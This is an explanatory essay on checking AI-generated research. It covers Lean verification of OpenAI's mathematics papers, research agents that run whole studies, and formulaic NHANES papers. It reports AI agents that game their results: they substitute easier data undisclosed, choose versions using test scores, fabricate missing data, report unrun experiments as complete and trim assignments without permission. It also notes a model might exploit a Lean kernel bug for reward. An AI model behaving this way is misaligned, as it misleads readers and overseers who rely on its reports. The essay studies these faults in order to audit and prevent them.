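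Someone who knows Lean can spot the Fermat slip in two lines of code. For newer mathematics, the statement alone can run to thousands of lines because mathlib lacks the definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's proof went through. This is decent evidence because most wrong definitions would make such a precise theorem false, but the proof could still go through if a wrong definition made the theorem easier.

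In OpenAI's release, the mismatch is often much cruder. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, covering 290 theorems by Buzzard's count. For around 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. The code proves that corollary, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, but the paper's main result still has to be checked by a reader or with more code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, believes that the code for another paper, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same gap.

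OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company released the manuscripts before some of the formalisations were complete. But people who can't read the code are the most likely to mistake "comes with Lean code" for "checked in Lean".

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, and checking this can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked him to look at its Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes, and the code compiled. Few referees could have compiled it without the company's help.

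Code can also stop compiling as Lean changes. *The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, describes applying Buzzard's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. Only one of the 25 sets of instructions for rerunning the checks named the Lean version it needed.

Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove the theorem as stated. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part. Both show up when Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem. In a huge body of AI-generated code, the proof file could also redefine a term, so that the theorem it proves only looks like the intended one. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, Reservoir, is meant to detect this. The user supplies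 a "challenge" file with the statement, a "solution" file with the proof and a list of permitted axioms. OpenAI's repository has a folder of Comparator challenges, so the company evidently had such tests in mind.

Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Lean has had a soundness bug, meaning one that could let the kernel accept a false theorem. An AI model rewarded whenever a proof passes might find such a bug before the developers do. The remedy is to run the proof through other, independently written kernels, because an exploit that works on one is unlikely to work on all of them. The latest version of Lean comes with four.

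All 26 of the website's files passed every kernel, but thirteen sentences on its pages overstated what the files proved. The sample is tiny and the site's own AI agents did the audit. Still, the pattern fits OpenAI's release, where the known gaps are also between the paper and the statement, not inside the kernel. Buzzard has no reason to think OpenAI's code will fail any of the tests, but nobody has yet run all of them systematically.

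In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says he believes results that have passed a Lean check, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That is true for anyone who hasn't studied the proof. But mathematicians also rely on hundreds of theorems whose proofs they have never read, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a Lean check.

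### The Navier–Stokes proof on paper and in Lean

On 8 September, a month before the October release, OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. An early version of the same model had proved that a smooth flow, under a suitable outside force, can develop a singularity in finite time. The result came with a paper and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) agree that the theorem is proved, but they argue that the Lean proof is different from the proof in OpenAI's paper and so gives readers no assurance about the paper.

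They start with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" of this that wrongly factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

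One would expect this from how autoformalisation works. The AI revises its code until Lean accepts it, using the written proof as a guide. If the written proof has a gap, the AI can finish only by proving the theorem some other way, and the procedure doesn't require it to report that it did so.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues found two steps that differ from the Lean code. One is a lemma that bounds a function's first m derivatives using the derivatives of another function, F. The paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean code needs m + 5. The paper's reasoning goes roughly like this. Split F into waves, each with a frequency k. Taking m derivatives can multiply a wave by about |k|ᵐ, and the operation in the lemma by about |k| more. Knowing m + 4 derivatives of F makes each wave smaller by |k|ᵐ⁺⁴. What remains shrinks like

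|k|^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = |k|⁻³

and in two dimensions such terms have a finite sum. The Lean code sums terms that shrink like |k|⁻⁴, which costs a fifth derivative. The paper's arithmetic works, so this mismatch is no sign of an error. But Lean has checked only the weaker bound, and a mathematician who cites the paper's version because "it was verified in Lean" would be mistaken.

The other mismatch, in a proof that the flow is unique, is more substantial. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between two flows. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes, and the code proves it by a different argument. The paper's bound does not follow from the Lean bound, so the Lean code does not verify this step of the written proof.

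Two examples from a paper of over 120 pages do not show how common such mismatches are. The researchers had also told ChatGPT what worried them before asking it to look for discrepancies, although they then checked both examples by hand. They stress that they are not claiming the written proof is wrong. They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, which rules out a perfect automatic translator for all possible texts. This result has much less bearing on an ordinary paper, where a specialist usually knows what the author meant.

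OpenAI could fairly answer that its repository promises formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers, and that it includes the main result. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have little doubt that the solution is correct, but they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a Navier–Stokes flow can blow up. Someone who wants to use the method on another equation needs the lemmas and the reasons behind them. For that reader, the mismatch is a verification failure, because the check was sound but did not test those parts of the argument.

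### Credit for earlier work

Lean does not check whether the ideas are new either. At the start of August, OpenAI had announced ten results by Astra, then its next major model. OpenAI said these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts soon found important recent work behind two of the results.

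One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the key argument first appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, but that the AI-written proof presented the argument as new. Miller called this systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

The other result shows that some groups, which are basic objects in algebra, are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them well. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found that the proof's main step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both papers, still called the proof creative. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier work in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for making it look as if progress on the problem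 had stalled. Much good mathematics combines known ideas, and his complaint, which is milder than Miller's, is about the announcement rather than the proof.

OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement. The same problem with attribution had come up in May, over a proof about an 80-year-old problem. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) quotes the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood as saying that the AI's paper failed to reference closely related ideas properly. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes result raised questions in September about unpublished work by outside mathematicians. This was more serious for people who use these tools, because it made them wonder whether they can safely discuss an unfinished discovery with a chatbot.

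A missing reference is harder to catch than an invented one because software has no title to search for. Only someone who knows the literature will notice, and that is often the person whose work was left out. The publisher benefited from this in August, whether or not anyone intended it, because a problem with no progress in a decade makes a better headline than one on which people had made progress three times. Releasing 722 papers at once greatly increases the number of references that could be missing without adding specialists who could notice.

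### Whether to release so much at once

Before the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent group of nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Edward Witten and Wood. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. Its members are unpaid and have no say in the company's decisions. They asked the mathematical community for views and received over 600 replies. The resulting advice, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), starts from the old norm that mathematicians who publish a paper should understand its argument, verify it themselves and take responsibility for it. After an important result, they also travel, give talks and answer questions.

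OpenAI put only its own name on the manuscripts, which Friedman considers highly unusual. A reader who gets stuck on a page has no named person to write to, and may not know whether anyone at the company has understood that page.

AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI declined, saying it needs such tests to develop tools for science. In an open letter, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. Many mathematicians see that purpose as understanding, and a list of correct answers does little to provide it.

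Avigad and colleagues find "astonishing and important mathematics" in the release, but also a remarkable disregard for readers. They write that most of the papers are impenetrable and that many differ from their Lean code in subtle or significant ways. theHigherGeometer passes on a similar complaint and reports that "Lance", presumably the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a better version of the Unique Games paper and got one. If rewriting a paper is that easy, OpenAI could have done it before publishing. Somebody would still have to check the rewritten proof, however, because it too might not match the Lean code.

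The case for releasing the work is still strong. Keeping it private would have left mathematicians, including doctoral students with three or four years to prove something, working on problems that OpenAI knew to be solved. A theorem that Lean has verified is also useful immediately, even if nobody likes the paper. The advisers themselves wanted AI companies to release significant results, as long as they did so responsibly. They objected to how the work is done and presented, and *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their description of the release as "the beginning, not the completion".

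OpenAI also disclosed more than it had before. In August, Willison (2026) had pointed out that the company gave the cost of each success, under $2,000, but not the number of problems it had tried and failed to solve. In October it gave the number of attempts, estimates of the computing used, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. It promised more formalisations, better citations and money for workshops.

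A release in stages might have served both sides. On the first day, OpenAI could have published the full list of solved problems, so that others could avoid working on them, along with the results whose main theorems Lean had checked. It could then have released each of the other papers once someone had checked and rewritten it. But mathematicians can't learn anything from a list without explanations. OpenAI had announced in September that it had many results, without giving details, and the advisers' survey asked about exactly that situation.

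### Who pays for the checking, and what readers are owed

Nearly 400 of the manuscripts came without Lean code. If a specialist needs 80 hours to check each one, checking all of these would take about 32,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work. The 80-hour figure is a guess, and probably too low for the hardest manuscripts. The model took about three hours to produce an average result. The gap between producing claims and checking them is wide in most fields, but here one of the world's richest AI companies produces the claims, and most of the checking falls to academics who aren't paid for it.

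Mathematicians also get little credit for checking AI proofs. A young mathematician who spends six months confirming that an AI's proof is right has no theorem to show for it. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss such problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change what they reward and put students and early-career mathematicians first. It also acknowledges that the changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

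Authors can check a formalisation of their own work far more easily than strangers can, because they know what they meant. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) says he was probably the worst student in a Lean course he took in 2025, yet about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that an AI had formalised his papers correctly. More than a dozen colleagues have now done the same. Taylor already knew the theorems, so he only had to read the Lean statements and compare, whereas a stranger reading one of OpenAI's manuscripts has to work out the theorem first.

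That is a good reason for the publisher to do this part. OpenAI could state for each paper which numbered theorem the Lean code proves, which Lean version it needs and which of Buzzard's tests it has passed. A note that the code for paper 194 proves only Corollary 5.4 would have taken a minute to write. A named mathematician could answer questions about each group of papers, and someone who knows the field could look for earlier work before the announcement. All of this would have cost very little compared with the millions of dollars the company spent on computing for Navier–Stokes. It would probably have delayed the release by weeks, which seems acceptable for results that nobody urgently needs.

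More Lean code will not automatically make checking easier. One new project aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code, and Hales reports that its founder invites people to imagine the next trillion lines. Avigad and colleagues like the goal but worry about the haste. They write that in February the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise a famous result on packing spheres in eight dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already formalising. The team tried to clean up the AI's code but found it easier to discard it and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so the purpose of formalising it was to produce code that others could build on.

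The Harvard group likewise wants subject experts to guide the building of reusable libraries, which is slower but would save a lot of reading later. Anyone who wants to be sure what Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups means must now work through thousands of lines of definitions that no expert is known to have checked. Once experts have checked those definitions and added them to mathlib, later readers can start with the theorem instead of checking the definitions themselves.

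## Research agents that run whole studies

A proof that Lean accepts is correct no matter how the author found it, but the reliability of an experimental result depends much more on how it was produced. If a paper reports that a new method is 82% accurate, readers need to know how many other versions the researchers tried, on which data, and whether they picked this one after seeing the scores. Someone on a human team usually knows this, but when a research agent does the whole study, possibly nobody knows until someone reads the trace log, the automatic record of what the agent did.

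### From a prompt to a paper

Most of these agents do machine-learning research, where they can run every experiment on a computer. At the core is a language model in a loop. It decides on a step, runs a command, reads the output and decides again. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems from 2025, use this loop to produce a paper in roughly six steps:

1. A person writes a prompt with the research question, and often the datasets and the measure of success.
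2. The agent writes a plan that names the method and the data it will use.
3. It writes the code, runs it, and tries to repair it when it crashes.
4. It produces several versions of the experiment, and an automatic scoring step picks the most promising one.
5. It writes the paper around the chosen version.
6. In some systems, another model reviews the draft and the agent revises it.

A person could check the work after any of these steps. The least wasteful time is after the second, before the agent has used any resources on experiments. After the fifth, the rejected versions are usually visible only in the log.

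Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, sorted 19 systems by when they take human feedback. In seven of them, including The AI Scientist v2, people mainly judge the finished product. Agent Laboratory also takes feedback between stages, and only four systems are built around steering or interrupting the agent while it works. Relying on the agent to ask for help worked poorly in the team's test. They gave an agent built on GPT-5-mini, a small model, a way to question its user and encouraged it to do so, but it asked one question in ten tasks.

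The speed of these systems makes them harder to supervise. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, report that an automated system called FARS finished 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026, at an average cost of $1,040. A person checking each step would have had a new paper to follow about every two and a quarter hours, on average.

### Four faults, tested one at a time

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested both open-source systems for four faults that human researchers also commit. They invented a task in which the agents had to develop a program that learned a hidden rule from examples. The examples were sequences of coloured shapes, each labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a rule such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The task existed nowhere online, so no model could have memorised the answers,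 and the researchers could control the difficulty and the noise.

They first tested how the systems chose benchmarks, the standard datasets researchers use to compare methods. Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to very hard but had random five-letter names. In some runs, the prompt also gave the best previous score on each dataset, and a high score meant the data was easy. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy data when it saw the previous scores. Easy datasets made up 47% of its choices with the scores and 18% without them.

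To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a program that had learned the true rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70% on the full test set. A much higher score means that the program had access to the test labels or that the test set was changed. Neither system trained on the test labels in any of its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five runs, scoring 97% to 100% in four of them, because it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. Its papers did not mention the change, and those of The AI Scientist v2 sometimes didn't either, so to a reader the scores would have looked like results on the official benchmark.

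To test whether the agents cherry-picked metrics, the researchers defined two equally sensible accuracy scores, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They then added errors to the test data that lowered one score more than the other. A cherry-picking agent would report only the higher score. Neither system did this consistently, though both reported their results carelessly. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape score in all 20 runs in which the prompt listed it first, even when it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs and used some other measure.

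The clearest fault was in how the systems choose which result to report. Machine-learning researchers normally compare versions on validation data and use the test data once, at the end, for an honest final measurement. Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and swapped the test scores so that the version with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. If the scoring step ignored test scores, its choices would have stayed the same. The share of trials in which each system picked the best and worst versions, as judged by training and validation results, changed a great deal:

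| System | Best version, original scores | Best version, swapped scores | Worst version, original scores | Worst version, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

The 49% shows that test scores influence which version the system reports. It does not estimate how often the system reports the wrong version, because real results are rarely this contradictory. A test set used to choose between versions can no longer provide an independent final measurement, even if the agent never trains on it.

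### The best of 30 equal variants

Suppose an agent tries 30 variants of a method. All of them are truly 80% accurate, exactly like the existing method, but chance moves each measured score up or down, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring 82% or more. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is

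1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

On average, the best of the 30 variants scores about 82%. The agent writes a paper on that variant and reports a two-point gain. The code runs and the score is real, but the method is no better than the old one. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the twenty useless drugs.

If the false gain came from a lucky random starting point in training, a few reruns of the winning variant will expose it by averaging about 80%. If the winner happened to suit the particular questions in the test set, reruns will give the same inflated score, and only new test data will expose the false gain.

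*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) did test coding agents on new data, from a later year than the data they had tuned on, and their gains shrank by two thirds. Selection may not explain the whole drop, because the later year may have been different. Runs that had broken the rules were also overrepresented among the highest scorers, so picking the top score tends to pick rule-breaking too. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, describe a similar result from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Removing the improper selection left little of the claimed improvement.

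The best safeguard is to set the final test in advance. An evaluation plan in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) withholds the final tests until the agent has committed to one candidate, which it then retrains from scratch. The plan also forbids dropping failed runs from the average.

### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an outsider could catch the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and had a language model from Google judge each project twice. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the trace log and the code. Accuracy improved most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80%.

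This is good evidence that the paper alone isn't enough, but much weaker evidence that an automatic audit is ready for use. The auditor was a 2025 model, not a human expert. The researchers also had to plant some of the faults, because the two systems hardly ever leaked data or misused metrics on their own, and planted faults may be easier to find. Even with the logs, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of the clean projects. If a journal received 1,000 agent-written papers and 100 had a fault, such an auditor would flag 78 of the faulty papers and 270 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would be faulty. The flags might still help decide which logs a person should read.

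Passing review is therefore weak evidence about these systems. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that predicts conference decisions with 69% balanced accuracy, compared with 66% for human reviewers. But a reviewer can agree with conference decisions without knowing whether the experiments took place as described.

### What developers found in their own systems

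Developers see the attempts that never become papers, and several have reported their failures openly. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* describes a system of six agents that tried four research ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI as the main author, and it passed a code audit there. People had chosen the ideas and toned down exaggerated claims.

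The agents in this system declared success on broken output, such as an error of exactly zero or a dummy reward signal. They ran experiments with a single random seed, so nobody could separate a real effect from a lucky start. In one case the agent tested its hypothesis even though its baseline, the existing method it was supposed to beat, performed 95% below the published level. When a training run timed out, the agent replaced the planned method with a much simpler one instead of finding the bug. The developers suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them poor sceptics, but they did not test this.

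*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, 2025) presents a system modelled on a student who receives a paper from a mentor and tries to improve on it. The system experiments "until improvements are achieved" and then writes up the result. An agent that keeps trying will eventually get a lucky score, so this stopping rule risks the best-of-30 problem unless fresh data confirm the improvement. Emami and colleagues cite Miyai's report, among others, for the finding that agents tend to fabricate data or results when a task is demanding.

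Eulig (2026) notes in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that outside evaluators found that 42% of the first AI Scientist's experiments failed. The paper also lists faults that developers of such systems have since reported themselves, including presenting a bug as an insight.

Yang and colleagues tested seven models from around the start of 2026 for fabrication, using 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The right answer was to stop and explain why. One task supplied a file of sensor readings with column headings but no data. Anthropic's Claude reported 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature figures, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist. All seven models made up missing data, although some disclosed it. Of the 231 runs, 34.2% had some integrity problem and 15.6% were outright misconduct. No model looked at test data or chose metrics to flatter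 its results in these tests, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' findings.

When Yang and colleagues changed the prompt to remove explicit pressure to complete the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models fabricated data just as often, but now usually disclosed it. This change is easy to make, though a supervisor still has to read the disclosure.

### Whether 2026 systems do better

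The systems that Luo and colleagues tested are now outdated. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025. The best test of recent agents is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. They had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times to improve their work.

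None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. 90 of them did not match their code, 85 had numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check. Six papers by its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Sol, passed, as did four by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. No papers by the other six agents passed.

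The standard is strict, since a paper fails if it misses a single criterion. If papers have to meet only 90% of the criteria, Astra passes with 13 papers and Sol and Opus 5.5 with nine each, but the other six agents still have none. The judge was GPT-6-Astra itself, which is another reason for caution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, and it passed 12 where the official judge had passed six. Opus 5.5 also rated the OpenAI agents' papers as the cleanest, so favouritism by the first judge probably doesn't explain their lead. The exact pass rates depend on the judge, but the gap between the best agents and the others looks real.

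An example from Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, shows how a false claim can arise without any intention to deceive. The model planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script left out one of the sizes for all four. It then wrote a program to check that everything had finished, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, even though four planned experiments never took place. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found such lenient self-checking in 58. In 21, the agent had cut down the assignment without permission, which is a small control failure.

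Some of the old faults have clearly become less common in the best agents. The official judge found no mismatch between paper and code in any of Astra's 15 papers. Leakage still occurred in 23 of the 135 papers, where the agent used data during development that it should have kept for the final test. Selective reporting is harder to assess, because the judge seldom recorded it but InnovationEval found plenty of it when experts read the transcripts.

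Honest reporting is also not enough to make a good study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days, $3,000 of model use and the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers objected, the agents mostly added caveats. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both attempts. They knew that an AI had written the attempts, which may have counted against the agents, and two papers are a tiny sample. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways.

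### Real numbers from the wrong run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 numerical results from 17 of the agents' papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 did exist in the agent's files but belonged to something else, so the common description of these failures as fabrication doesn't fit them. Adjusted for how the team drew its sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. One paper credited its new method with a score that the baseline had achieved. Another gave the result of a single run as the average of three. A third reported a "multiplier" of 1.57, which matched only a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

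Automatically searching the agent's files for a number reported in the paper is therefore a nearly useless check. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the results file. When it certified a number, it was right 92% of the time (78 of 85). But it left most numbers uncertified, and most of these were fine, so a journal could use it to reduce how many numbers a person has to check, but not to accuse anyone.

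### Results that held up

Based on the same hand-checked sample, after adjustment, 77% of the numerical results in one batch of papers and 69% in a second batch, which did not include GPT-6-Astra, came from the experiment that the paper named. These rates are better than the pass rates suggest but still far below what readers expect. The agents' papers contained about 147 such numbers on average, so at these rates a typical paper would have about 34 to 46 that readers could not trace, and the traceable ones could still come from bad experiments.

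In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two outside AI models reviewed five papers by agents that had chosen their own question. The reviewers gave the papers 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. They saw only the papers, and Luo and colleagues' auditor did no better than chance under the same condition.

The strongest results come from tasks where the agent's work can be checked without relying on the agent's own account. Kirgis and colleagues list several in which agents reportedly beat human experts, such as finding faster ways to train a small language model, where a program measures the speed and quality of every attempt. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that improved on known mathematical results by proposing programs and keeping those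 that scored best in an automatic test. Laboratory experiments have also confirmed some of the hypotheses of Co-Scientist, the agent behind the liver drugs, on new uses for existing drugs and on antibiotic resistance. But scientists set Co-Scientist's goals, steered it between rounds and relied on lab experiments to test its hypotheses, so these successes don't show that an agent can be trusted to run and report a whole study alone.

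### Who keeps the log

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals ask for the trace log and code with every agent-written paper. According to Mo, no major journal requires this. Many developers could not easily comply with such a rule. Of the 24 research systems Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to retrace a run.

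Asking the agent to keep good records is not enough. Lee and colleagues told the agents which files to supply, in some cases including a plan timestamped before the evaluation, but 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. Yang and colleagues saw a model fill gaps in a laboratory procedure with invented settings and attribute them to the literature. The software that runs the agent should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't edit it.

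Complete logs are long. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the Chinese model Kimi K3 took a median of 4,409 steps per paper. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person about 12 hours. Mo suggests stopping work at fixed points until a person approves it, for example when the agent moves from exploring to testing a hypothesis, or after a set amount of computing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues propose a simpler fix for the most common error, which is to have the paper pull each number directly from the results file instead of letting the agent retype it. A log can also show how many variants the agent tried, which is what readers of the best-of-30 paper most needed to know. That number fits on a single line beside the result.

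## Template papers built on public health data

When hundreds of separate teams search the same public dataset, each team can honestly report that it ran a single test, and no trace log shows how many analyses they ran in total. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examined papers that used the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) to link one factor to one health condition. The number of such papers had risen very quickly.

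### How to make one

NHANES aims to recruit around 10,000 people every two years. It combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and the latest survey has over 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free software packages will fetch and prepare it.

An author picks a factor and a disease, say vitamin C and depression, and runs a standard regression that adjusts for variables such as age, sex, smoking and education. If the p-value is below 0.05, the author writes a paper with a title like "Association of vitamin C intake with depression: a cross-sectional study". To produce another paper, the author only has to change the factor. With 700 variables there are 244,650 possible pairs, and even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would have p-values below 0.05.

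A language model can also do the writing. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, had chatbots rewrite published NHANES papers as three "new" manuscripts. They also changed the survey years and adjusted the numbers to look plausible, so the results were fake. Each manuscript took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker found no single source that matched more than 5% of the text, the usual warning level. The team did not claim that the manuscripts would get past a careful editor or reviewer.

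### The growth in NHANES papers

Suchak and colleagues searched PubMed and Scopus for titles that contained "NHANES", a form of "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results and kept 341 papers from 147 journals. About four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021. There were 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

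A title search misses papers with other titles, and it exaggerates growth if titles become more alike. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of NHANES papers with the survey's name in the title rose from 21.5% in 2022 to 43.4% in 2025. The total number of NHANES papers also doubled between 2022 and 2024. Together these changes could produce roughly a fourfold rise in matches, so the jump from 33 to 190 probably overstates how much more common this kind of study became.

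Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and the same outcome as another paper, with at most small differences in survey years, age range or sex. Six papers in one year linked the same "oxidative balance score" to chronic kidney disease. Duplicates rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024. Coincidence does not easily explain this increase, because if authors chose their topics independently, doubling the number of papers would roughly quadruple coincidental matches.

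Authors can also choose which survey years to analyse. Suchak and colleagues looked at 14 papers on one marker of inflammation and found that only four used all the available years. Two of the papers linked the marker to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. This can have an innocent explanation, for example if the survey did not measure another variable every year. But the ten surveys between 1999 and 2018 alone offer 55 unbroken runs of years, and an author can try several and report only the one with the best result.

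### Correcting for the false discovery rate

The standard correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, discards many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It aims to keep the false discovery rate below a chosen level, such as 5% of the reported findings. It works like this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05.
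3. Find the last p-value on the list that is within its limit. Keep it and every p-value above it.

Here are ten invented p-values, each from a test of a different factor:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | no | no |
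| 6 | 0.034 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.046 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.300 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.050 | no | no |

Eight of the ten p-values are below 0.05, but only four survive. The third exceeds its own limit but survives because the fourth is within its limit. If none of the factors mattered, about 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 of the p-values would be 0.019 or lower by chance. Four of them are, so the estimated false share is 0.19 / 4, or just under 5%. For the first eight, the same calculation gives 0.46 / 8, or nearly 6%, which is too high.

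Suppose only the eight significant results are published, and a reader applies the correction to those. With eight tests, the limit for the largest p-value is 0.05, and 0.046 is below it. The correction therefore removes none of the eight, because the reader doesn't know to account for the two tests that failed.

### The 28 depression papers

Depression was the most studied condition in the sample, with 28 papers, 24 of them from 2023 or 2024. None had corrected for false discoveries. When Suchak and colleagues applied the correction to all 28 results as one set of tests, 13 remained significant.

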